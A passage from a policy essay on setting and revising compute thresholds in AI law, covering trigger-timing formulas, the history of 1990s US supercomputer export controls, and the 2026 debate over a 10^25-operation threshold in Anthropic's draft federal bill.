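The table gives the trigger as a percentage of the critical level. The 31-month column matches California's slower route.

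| Growth per year | D = 3 months | D = 18 months | D = 31 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 90% | 54% | 35% |
| 2-fold | 84% | 35% | 17% |
| 4-fold | 71% | 13% | 2.8% |
| 6-fold | 64% | 6.8% | 1.0% |

The right-hand column is unworkable for anything that grows quickly. A trigger at 1 percent of the critical level would go off almost as soon as anyone began counting, when the evidence was too thin to justify a change. Cutting D helps far more than searching for a better trigger level, and letting an agency change the number cuts D the most.

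For a quantity that falls, the trigger should be set above the critical level, at C × g^D, where C is the critical level, g is the factor by which the quantity falls each year, and D is the response time in years. Suppose the training compute needed for a dangerous capability falls sixfold a year. Developers escape California's law once they can reach that capability with 10^26 operations. If the response takes 18 months, the review should start when the capability still takes about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. If the first model with the capability took less than that, a review would start too late, and only a step taken in advance will help.

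The formula assumes that g stays the same. If growth in the office example rises from twofold to fourfold a year just after the trigger is reached at 35 models, the office will again have 283 models 18 months later. A cautious regulator would set the trigger using the upper end of the estimates for g, since triggering too early only leads to an early review.

Some premises can fail suddenly. A leading company could publish its best model's weights on any day, and no trigger level can provide 18 months' notice. The legislature would therefore have to decide beforehand what an agency may do if that happens.

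### Keeping noise from starting reviews

A trigger that goes off for no reason soon loses its authority. Three rules reduce false alarms, and each has a cost.

Requiring a result to persist means waiting for it to appear at two checks in a row, which adds to the response time D. If checks happen every six months and the measured quantity doubles every year, an 18-month response becomes a 24-month one, and the trigger has to drop from 35 to 25 percent of the critical level.

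A regulator can also require two measures to agree. If two independent measures each raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time, as Ho and colleagues' method did in simulations, both would do so at once only about 14 percent of the time. But capability scores and METR's time horizons track each other closely, so they may not be independent, and a shared flaw could make both wrong. Requiring agreement also misses more real changes. If two independent measures each detect 80 percent of real changes, only 64 percent will be detected by both.

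Using different levels to open and close a review stops it from opening and closing repeatedly. Suppose a review opens when six developers are near the frontier, and five successive counts are 5, 6, 5, 6 and 4. If the review closes whenever the count falls below six, it opens and closes twice. If it closes only at four or fewer, it opens once and stays open until the last count.

### How planned reviews have fared

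Researchers call this kind of rule planned adaptation. McCray, Oye and Petersen used the term for programmes that commit to revising a rule as knowledge improves and also fund research to improve that knowledge. They found only a few such programmes in their 2010 survey of US environmental, health and safety regulation.

Their leading example is the US standard for fine particles in the air. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air-quality standards every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. When the agency set its first limit for fine particles in 1997, the evidence was disputed. Congress then funded a large research programme, and an independent reanalysis confirmed the main health studies. The agency later tightened the annual limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024.

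So the rule followed the evidence, but rarely on time. The agency finished its particle reviews in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, at intervals of six to ten years. The 1997 decision came when it did because the American Lung Association had sued over the missed deadline and won. A missed date is easy to prove in court, but a breach of the AI Act's "when necessary" would be much harder to prove.

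Other evidence on compulsory reviews is discouraging. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office studied reviews of existing rules at nine agencies. The most common result of reviews required by statute was no change, while reviews that agencies chose to conduct led to action more often. Agencies tend to choose rules they already suspect need changing, so this doesn't prove that the compulsory reviews were a waste. But it is a reason to give the reviewer a specific failed premise instead of a general instruction to look at the rule again.

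Adaptive policy pathways also include a plan for the replacement. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues set out the method in 2013, mainly for water management. Planners list the possible measures, work out the conditions under which each would stop meeting its goal, and map which measures could follow it. For a compute threshold, the map might start with a cut to 10^25, which would last about 15 months if algorithms improve sixfold a year. Planners would therefore have to start preparing the next measure, a capability ranking, immediately.

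London's flood defences follow a plan of this type, Thames Estuary 2100. After the plan's first full review, the Environment Agency brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. Monitoring changed the plan without a disaster to prompt it, though sea level rises by millimetres a year and the planners still had decades to act.

### Legal certainty for companies

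Bertuzzi presents the European threshold as a conflict between adaptability and predictability. Companies can fairly complain about rules that change, because a developer plans a large training run months ahead, and a threshold that drops halfway through could impose duties it hadn't budgeted for. SB 53's review criteria, as Public.Law reproduces them, already favour definitions that developers can apply before training. There is also a democratic objection to letting an official extend a law's reach without a vote. The legislature can partly meet it by fixing the purpose, the permitted range and the evidence the official must use.

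However, a fixed text gives companies less certainty than it seems to. Newsom rejected a shutdown requirement in 2024, signed SB 53 without one in 2025 and recommended emergency shutdown powers in 2026. A company that planned around SB 53 had little warning of the 2026 recommendation. With a published indicator and a known trigger level, it could have seen that a review was approaching. Ziosi and colleagues write that governments face a dilemma, because acting too early can entrench poor policy and waiting can leave society exposed. Moving a number within limits set in advance makes both mistakes less serious, because officials can correct the number at the next review.

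Notice periods also help, but they require an earlier trigger. Ninety days' notice adds about a quarter of a year to D. With an 18-month response, this lowers the trigger from 35 to 30 percent of the critical level under yearly doubling, and from 6.8 to 4.3 percent under sixfold yearly growth. A legislature could reserve the full notice period for expensive duties, such as audits, and apply cheap ones, such as disclosing a compute total, immediately.

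## An earlier compute threshold: US export controls on computers

The United States has had a computing threshold in its rules before. In the 1990s, companies needed a licence to export computers to many countries if the computers' performance exceeded a set number of Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials raised that number seven times between 1994 and 2002. From 1995 they also had a written list of the assumptions behind the policy and a method for testing them.

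An Mtops rating measures a computer's speed, unlike the thresholds in AI laws that count the total operations used to train a model. A machine rated at 2,000 Mtops, one of the thresholds set in 1996, would take about 1.6 billion years to perform 10^26 operations.

### From a list of machines to a number

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their exports of the ten or so fastest models. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, reports that manufacturers complained of seemingly arbitrary decisions under the unpublished terms, and that in 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a threshold of 195 Mtops.

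Within two years that number was out of date. In early 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics challenged President Clinton to lift the limit because the company's desktop workstations for engineers and designers now exceeded it. His administration proposed 2,000 Mtops that September, but Japan had to agree, and the two governments settled on 1,500, which took effect in February 1994. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them.

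### Three premises and a way to test them

Goodman and colleagues set out three premises that the policy needed, and thought that all three had held during the Cold War:

- Some problems of great importance to national security can't be solved properly without high-performance computers.
- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on those problems.
- High-performance computers have features that make effective control possible.

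If either of the first two failed, the policy would have no purpose. If the third failed, it could not work.

The study derived a range of acceptable thresholds from these premises. The bottom of the range was the lowest performance level at which control was feasible. Military uses set the top, because a threshold above the performance an important use required would leave machines capable of that use uncontrolled. If machines that could not be controlled were powerful enough for every important use, no threshold could satisfy the premises.

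To find the lower bound, Goodman and colleagues looked for the most powerful computer that governments and manufacturers could no longer track. They considered a model's size, age and price, how many had been sold, whether dealers sold it, and how easily a buyer could upgrade it. Silicon Graphics' Challenge series was hard to control on almost every count. Customers had installed several thousand, many bought through third parties. A small version below the threshold cost a few hundred thousand dollars or less, and the buyer could later add processors until the machine was powerful enough that it would have needed a licence.

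The researchers assumed that a computer model could no longer be controlled about two years after it first shipped, once a second-hand market had formed. They also checked what Russia, China and India could build, and found that ordinary Western machines now outperformed most or all of it. This gave a lower bound of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops for mid-1995, roughly three times the threshold then in force. They expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 Mtops by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

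For the military uses, they asked the people who ran each application which was the smallest computer that would do the job, then looked up its rating. Many research applications needed less than 1,000 Mtops. Nuclear weapons and code-breaking had been the traditional reasons for the policy, but designing a first-generation nuclear weapon and much code-breaking were also possible on computers whose export could not be controlled. However, one group of uses, including developing acoustic sensors and processing radar images, started at about 7,000 Mtops, and another, including military weather forecasting, started at about 10,000.

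A threshold between the lower bound and 7,000 therefore satisfied the premises about military uses and control. The researchers tested the premise about countries of concern much less thoroughly. They included a general table of what selected countries could do and left the real assessment to foreign-policy makers and the intelligence services.

They recommended repeating the analysis at least once a year. They warned that governments tended to put off reviews until industry had built up a lot of pressure.

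### The 1996 thresholds

President Clinton announced a new policy in October 1995, and it took effect in January 1996, nine months after work on the study began. It sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Exporters to Tier 3 countries, which included Russia, China, India and Pakistan, needed a licence for computers above 2,000 Mtops if the buyer was military or involved in weapons proliferation, and above 7,000 Mtops if the buyer was civilian.

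The General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, examined the decision in *Export Controls* (1998). The 7,000 figure matched the study, but 2,000 was well below the level the study gave as controllable. Officials could not explain or document how they had chosen the 2,000 figure.

GAO also criticized the study for setting only vague limits for its controllability factors. For example, the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from about 200 to several thousand. The researchers also had not assessed how countries of concern could use the machines, although the government had asked them to. The principal author replied that the government didn't collect enough data for such an assessment. In a companion report, GAO found that, except for nuclear weapons, the executive branch had still not identified how particular countries might use such computers,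 or at what performance levels. The Energy Department finished its study of nuclear uses in June 1998, two and a half years after the thresholds rose.

GAO and the Stanford researchers were asking partly different questions about whether the computers could be controlled. GAO asked whether tier 3 countries could easily buy machines above 2,000 Mtops from foreign makers without restrictions, and concluded that they could not. The Stanford researchers asked whether anyone could keep track of American machines after their sale. Both answers could be right, and the premise that "these computers are controllable" is too vague to determine which one should count. The Commerce Department called foreign availability an outdated Cold War concept, but GAO pointed out that in its own report to Congress that year, the department had called it the key to setting control levels.

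### Congress adds a waiting period

The 1996 policy made exporters responsible for judging whether a tier 3 buyer was civilian or military. Licences for fast computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Meanwhile, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and was fined $8.5 million.

Congress tightened the controls in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any machine above 2,000 Mtops to a tier 3 country, and the government had ten days to object. The President could raise the notification level, but the change would take effect only six months after he sent Congress a report justifying it. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006),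 the justification had to cover foreign availability, the military uses possible at the new level, and the effect on national security. This came close to a legal duty to re-examine the assumptions behind the threshold before every increase.

The reports that followed did not do this well. In 2000 testimony, also titled *Export Controls*, GAO said that the executive branch had not clearly stated which security interests the controls protected at each performance level. The executive branch had justified the July 1999 increase by saying that computers at those levels were "widely available" and "uncontrollable". Neither law nor regulation defined these terms, so GAO could not assess the justification.

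The table shows how the main threshold for tier 3 rose. The figures come from GAO and from McLoughlin and Fergusson. The lower threshold for military buyers ended in 2000.

| Announced | Licence needed for civilian buyers above | Time since the previous change |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 Mtops | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 42 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 7 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 7 months |
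| January 2001 | 85,000 | 4 months |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 12 months |

In October 2000 Congress cut a notification period to 60 days. McLoughlin and Fergusson give its earlier length as 120 days, the notice required for moving a country out of tier 3. But higher thresholds also began to take effect sooner after they were announced. The changes announced on February 1, 2000 took 195 days to take effect, and those announced on January 2, 2002 took 62 days.

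### Ordinary chips and clusters

The thresholds had to rise because ordinary computers kept reaching them. In 1998, according to GAO, a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip had a rating of 408 Mtops, more than twice the figure that defined a supercomputer in 1991. By 2004, most new desktop computers had ratings between 6,000 and 12,000 Mtops. The 2002 threshold of 190,000 was the rating of a popular type of server with 32 Itanium processors, and press reports said the chip's introduction had prompted the change.

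Clusters, which are groups of separate computers that work on one problem over a network, were a harder problem. Each machine can be below the threshold while the group is far above it, and the parts are just workstations, standard network equipment and free software. Goodman and colleagues acknowledged in 1995 that most clusters were uncontrollable, but left clusters out of the lower bound. The links between the machines were 10 to 100 times worse than those inside an integrated supercomputer, so clusters mainly suited work that divided into nearly independent parts. The researchers asked for a separate study of networked machines.

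A 1998 follow-up by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found that the controls were still viable but much weaker, and that it was becoming difficult to identify a use that strongly satisfied all three premises. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that Chinese buyers were clustering less powerful machines to get more computing power. Clustering didn't require buyers to break the rules by upgrading individual American machines, and in 1998 agencies gave GAO no evidence that countries of concern had done so.

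By early 2001, GAO, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, had all called for the US to stop basing its export controls on Mtops. CSIS thought no other measure of hardware would work either.

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, approved a replacement for Mtops called "adjusted peak performance". It too measures hardware, specifically how many high-precision additions and multiplications a computer can perform per second, in weighted trillions. Goodman and colleagues had suggested re-examining Mtops in 1995, partly because it ignored memory and the speed of connections between processors. The United States adopted the new measure 11 years later, in 2006, after changing the Mtops threshold many times.

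### Whether stating the premises helped

The 1995 study mainly helped by letting other people check the decision. GAO could show that the 2,000 figure conflicted with the government's own evidence, and that nobody had properly tested the premise about countries of concern. Stating the premises did not clearly make correction faster. The study led to a new rule within nine months, but in 1993 and 1994 the government had gone from proposal to new threshold in five months without any such analysis.

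The value of that scrutiny depended on the tests used. When the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration announced the follow-up study in May 1998, it said the 1995 predictions had proved correct because machines above 2,000 Mtops were widely available by 1997. But the 1995 study had predicted that machines of about 7,500 Mtops would be beyond control by then. A premise record that fixed in advance what would count as failure would have made it harder to substitute the easier test.

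The longest delay came before anyone proposed a change. The study forecast that the 7,000 Mtops threshold would fall below the controllable range by 1997, but the government didn't announce an increase until July 1999. A rise in the range's lower bound from 4,200 Mtops in mid-1995 to 16,000 at the end of 1999 averages about 35 percent a year. At that rate, the bound rises 16 percent during a six-month wait and nearly triples during a 42-month one. Requiring the government to carry out the yearly review would have saved more time than shortening the waiting period.

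Officials could also raise the threshold more easily than they could abandon it. In January 2001, Clinton said he supported ending controls on high-performance computers because no meaningful standard existed, but the 1998 act required him to keep them. He raised the tier 3 threshold to 85,000 instead. In May 2003, the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's requirements.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

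Unlike the export controls, training compute thresholds cannot be avoided by clustering computers, because the total includes operations on every machine used for the training run. They also do not depend on restricting access to computers. Export controls on fast computers lost their purpose once a hostile government could freely buy equivalent machines, but California can require a safety framework from a developer even if chips are easy to obtain.

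Today's export controls on AI chips are a closer parallel. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes remote access to powerful chips through cloud services as a path of least resistance for buyers who can't import the hardware. The assumption that restricting chip exports also restricts access to computing power can therefore fail even if no chips cross a border.

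Evidence was much easier to get in the 1990s. An analyst could calculate a computer's rating from its hardware specifications, and a public list covered most of the world's 500 fastest installations. The total compute used to train an AI model is often secret, so a yearly review of an AI threshold would require disclosures that the Stanford researchers didn't need.

The biggest difference is what officials should do when a premise fails. Goodman and colleagues observed that the computing needed for a given military use tends to fall as algorithms improve, much as the training compute needed for a given AI capability does. This trend was a reason for export controls to give up on protecting that use and raise the threshold, but it is a reason to lower the threshold in a law meant to cover dangerous AI models. All seven changes to the Mtops threshold were increases, and exporters wanted them,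 so they set no precedent for lowering a threshold against the wishes of the companies it covers.

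## Why loosening and tightening a rule are not symmetrical

Lowering a compute threshold tightens a law by bringing more developers under it, and raising the threshold loosens the law. Officials can set the threshold too low and burden harmless companies, or too high and miss dangerous models. These mistakes are not equally harmful, so tightening a rule may require much less evidence than loosening it.

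### How much evidence is enough

Let p be the probability that the present rule is missing a real danger. C_over is the cost of tightening the rule if the danger doesn't exist, and C_miss is the cost of leaving it alone if the danger does. Tightening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_over, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Tightening is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > C_over / (C_over + C_miss)

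If a missed danger does nine times as much harm as needless tightening, a legislature should tighten the rule once the chance that the danger is real exceeds 10 percent. Evidence that meets this threshold may be too weak to win an ordinary civil lawsuit, where a claim has to be more likely true than not. Loosening a strict rule takes much stronger evidence, because its opponents have to show at least a 90 percent chance that the danger isn't real.

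Both results come from the same 10 percent line. A government that uses this formula and then demands extra proof before loosening counts the same harm twice, unless it has a separate reason, such as the cost of changing the rule. Suppose every change costs 0.5, in either direction, because companies have to rewrite their procedures and officials have to learn new ones. Tightening is then worthwhile above 15 percent and loosening below 5 percent. Between those figures, it is better to leave the rule as it is.

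The formula also assumes that a stricter rule removes the danger, which a duty to publish a safety framework certainly doesn't. A possible catastrophe is a weaker reason to adopt a rule that would do little to prevent it. If the stricter rule would prevent only a fifth of the harm, for example, the preventable harm from a miss falls from 9 to 1.8, and the probability needed to justify the rule rises to 36 percent.

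Estimating p is difficult because the two mistakes leave different evidence. Companies that a law covers needlessly can document their costs and have lobbyists to present them, while a dangerous model below the threshold may go unnoticed until it causes an accident. Until then, the rule tends to look stricter than it needs to be. After an accident, the bias can reverse, because officials who expect blame only for visible victims will keep a strict rule too long. When a drug regulator approves a harmful medicine, for example, the victims can be identified, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if it had not delayed a good one.

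### Harm that nobody can undo

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between preserving wild land and developing it. A government that preserves the land can develop it later, but one that builds a dam can't get the wilderness back. If a government expects to learn more about the land's value, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value, even if the government doesn't mind risk.

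Being able to correct a mistake early can greatly reduce the harm it does. Suppose that over five years a needlessly strict rule would do 1 unit of harm, and a loose rule would do 9 if the danger is real, with the harm spread evenly over that time. A study will show after six months whether the danger is real. If officials can then correct either mistake, it does only a tenth of the harm. Both harms shrink by the same proportion, so tightening the rule during the study is still worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 10 percent.

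Suppose a company is about to publish the model's weights. If the model is dangerous, waiting for the study loses the full 9, because nobody can recall the copies. A temporary rule that delays publication loses only 0.1 if the model is harmless. The probability of danger needed to justify the rule falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 9), or about 1.1 percent.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues for blocking a dangerous model first and debating it afterwards. He distinguishes frontier AI from ordinary workplace hazards because some mistakes with it would be permanent, such as losing control over the future.

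But tightening can do permanent damage too. A start-up that closes because of a six-month rule may not reopen when the rule expires, and its researchers may have left the field. If all of C_over is lost in those six months, the line goes back up to 10 percent. The economist Robert Pindyck argued in 2000 that, in environmental policy, irreversible damage is a reason to act early, while money that companies can't recover is a reason to wait. Mowshowitz himself thinks the federal government's ad hoc blocking of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 permanently harmed relations with allies and American technology's reputation for reliability.

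Officials have to ask which losses are permanent in each case. Delaying the publication of a model's weights for six months is usually easy to reverse and publishing them is not, so the case for a short delay is strong. The case for yearly audits is weaker when models stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can still withdraw them. Any delay also needs an accompanying study, because without one officials will know no more in six months than they do now.

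### Whether rules only ever grow

People who favour precaution want governments to tighten rules quickly and loosen them slowly. Critics reply that in practice the loosening tends never to happen. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described a ratchet in the growth of American government, which expanded during wars and depressions and shrank afterwards, but not to the size it would otherwise have been. AI rules could plausibly follow the same pattern, because auditors come to depend on the work the rules create, and large companies that have already paid to comply may like a rule that costs their next competitor money.

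The volume of regulation, the usual evidence for this asymmetry, is a poor measure of strictness, because exemptions also take up pages and new industries need rules that older ones didn't. The US Code of Federal Regulations grew from about 71,000 pages in 1975 to about 186,000 in 2019, but the page count doesn't show how much of that growth made rules stricter.

Rules can be loosened as well as tightened. In 1978 Congress voted to end federal control of airline fares and routes, and the agency responsible had closed by the start of 1985. Bank supervision is a closer parallel to an AI threshold. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress applied stricter supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter standards to banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion,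 failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that lower standards and less assertive supervision had contributed, although the bank had also managed its interest-rate risk badly. The case suggests that loosening a size threshold can be a costly mistake.

AI rules have loosened quickly so far. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after President Biden signed it. He didn't need evidence that one of the order's premises had failed, and he didn't replace its reporting duty with an equivalent one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that, through June 2026, the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

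The federal government then tightened again, without a statute. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives who had backed deregulation told Politico this was worse than anything Biden had proposed. California also tightened with Governor Newsom's September order.

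That record suggests that AI rules move back and forth between stricter and looser, rather than only getting stricter. But it covers only three years, and officials often loosened rules before companies had spent much on complying with them. New York amended its law before it took effect, and the Commerce Department dropped its AI diffusion framework two days before companies had to comply. Whether AI rules become harder to loosen once an auditing industry depends on them is still unknown.

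### The dispute over a 10^25 line

In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, but only if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic based the compute threshold on how much compute potentially dangerous models currently seem to need. It said that this amount may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

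In October, a draft bill based on the framework leaked. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, confirmed that the company had shared it with a few congressional offices. The draft differs from the framework in a way that matters to small companies. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft has two tiers and a $500 million revenue test, but defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^25 operations.

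David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the draft on October 17, predicting that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. On November 30 he added that the proposed threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations behind leading models, and that richer companies could absorb the costs more easily (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

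His warning about start-ups is weak against the June framework, which would exempt a company with $20 million in revenue and a modest research budget. It is stronger against the October draft, which counts the original training run and later fine-tuning together. Some lawyers read California's similar wording to mean that a company fine-tuning someone else's model must include the original run. If the draft is read the same way, every company that fine-tunes Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B would be a frontier developer. That model was released in 2024 and is now far behind the frontier, but training it took 3.8 × 10^25 operations by Meta's figure. With a threshold of 10^26, hardly any company has this problem. The effect on companies would depend on the duties in the lower tier, which are light in California.

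The figure of 10^27 looks wrong for at least one leading company, given what Kaplan disclosed about Anthropic's 2026 models. For the models below 10^26, the gap that Sacks described is less than tenfold.

The argument about fixed costs doesn't depend on that figure. A compliance cost of $2 million a year is 10 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 million and 0.02 percent for one that earns $10 billion. This is why critics suspect large laboratories of supporting rules that protect them from competition. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to that charge in August by saying that the effect of regulation depends on what it contains, and that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies. The June framework's revenue and spending tests support him, but the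 draft's broader definition gives critics a better case.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal testing centre, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with companies, and update it regularly. It also wants the definition to cover relatively few models. Those aims are compatible only while few models are dangerous. If 60 models could help with a biological weapon, the definition would have to cover all 60.

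Some of these disagreements are about facts that somebody could measure. Others would remain even if everyone had the same data.

| Question in dispute | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| How much compute do leading models take? | Totals from every leading developer |
| How many companies would a 10^25 line reach? | A count of developers above it, with and without those that only fine-tune |
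| What would the rule cost a small company? | Accounts from companies in California's lower tier |
| Can models between 10^25 and 10^26 give dangerous help? | Expert tests of those models |
| How much competition is worth giving up for a smaller chance of catastrophe? | No indicator; legislators have to choose |
| Is the law meant for frontier models or for dangerous ones? | No indicator; legislators have to choose |

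Suppose two legislators agree that there is a 5 percent chance that the present rule is missing a real danger. One thinks that missing the danger would do 9 times as much harm as tightening the rule needlessly. That makes tightening worthwhile only if the chance is above 10 percent, so this legislator votes against it. The other thinks it would do 99 times as much harm, which lowers the threshold to 1 percent, and votes in favour. Better data on compute won't settle their disagreement, because it is about the relative harms. Sacks probably disagrees with Anthropic about the probability as well, since he told an interviewer that concern about AI harm was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

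Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime. Liability has the advantage that nobody needs to choose a compute threshold, and a harmless company pays little. But it works much less well for the harms considered here. A company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for only 1 percent of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

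### Who can move the line

The law often makes it easier to loosen a rule than to tighten it, or the reverse, whatever the evidence. Under the 1998 export control act, for example, a president who raised the Mtops notification level had to wait six months for the change to take effect. In the EU, the Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change.

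US courts review an agency's formal decisions to loosen or tighten a rule in much the same way. In *State Farm* (1983), a federal agency had withdrawn a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags in cars, and the Supreme Court held that it had to justify the withdrawal as it would a new rule. But an agency can also loosen a rule informally by no longer enforcing it, and under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) courts will rarely review that decision. An agency can't create a new duty simply by announcing that it will enforce it.

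Congress has sometimes made rules easier to tighten than to loosen. A statute on appliance efficiency lets the Energy Department tighten its standards but forbids it to weaken them. In 2004 a federal appeals court relied on that ban to reject a weaker standard for air conditioners. A similar ban would work badly for a compute threshold, because officials could never raise the threshold if it came to cover hundreds of harmless models.

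The leaked draft AI bill would leave the regulator with little power to tighten the rules. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Read literally, this part of the test sets C_miss at zero, which raises the required probability to 100 percent. A judge is unlikely to read it that literally, since the department's case would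 focus on the danger. But a sentence requiring the court to weigh both harms would remove the doubt.

Cimino's defence is that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody uses the power. He also said Anthropic would revise the draft's language on state laws.

### Designs for moving in both directions

The simplest design uses equal standards. The same panel applies the same probability threshold whether the evidence points to tightening or loosening, and any difference in treatment comes from the estimated harm of a mistake in each direction. Companies can see that the procedure isn't rigged against them. This design works well where officials can easily reverse a mistake, as with a duty to disclose compute totals, but badly where a mistake in one direction is permanent, unless officials account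 for that in their estimates of harm.

Temporary tightening suits a danger that is urgent and uncertain. Anthropic's framework suggests that an agency might impose emergency measures that lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them, and the leaked draft would let a court suspend a model for an initial 45 days. The period has to be long enough to learn more about the danger. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 11 weeks, so a 45-day suspension would have to be extended to cover a study of that length.

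Temporary measures also tend to last. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. A law could guard against this by allowing only one renewal, and only on evidence that didn't exist when the measure began.

Legislators can insist that a replacement be working before they remove a rule that people already rely on. Anthropic applies this idea to state laws in its framework, arguing that Congress should override them only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures on catastrophic risk. But it is hard to decide what counts as an equivalent. Hashim considers the company's draft too weak, and Calvin thinks the draft would probably make it harder than it is today to get a court order restricting a frontier model.

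Waiting for a replacement can also create the ratchet that critics fear, because anyone who likes the old rule can keep it by delaying the new one. A deadline helps prevent this. If California wanted to replace its 10^26 threshold with a capability ranking, it could run both for a year and publish the models that appear on only one list. The compute threshold would then lapse unless the panel had found a dangerous model that the ranking missed.
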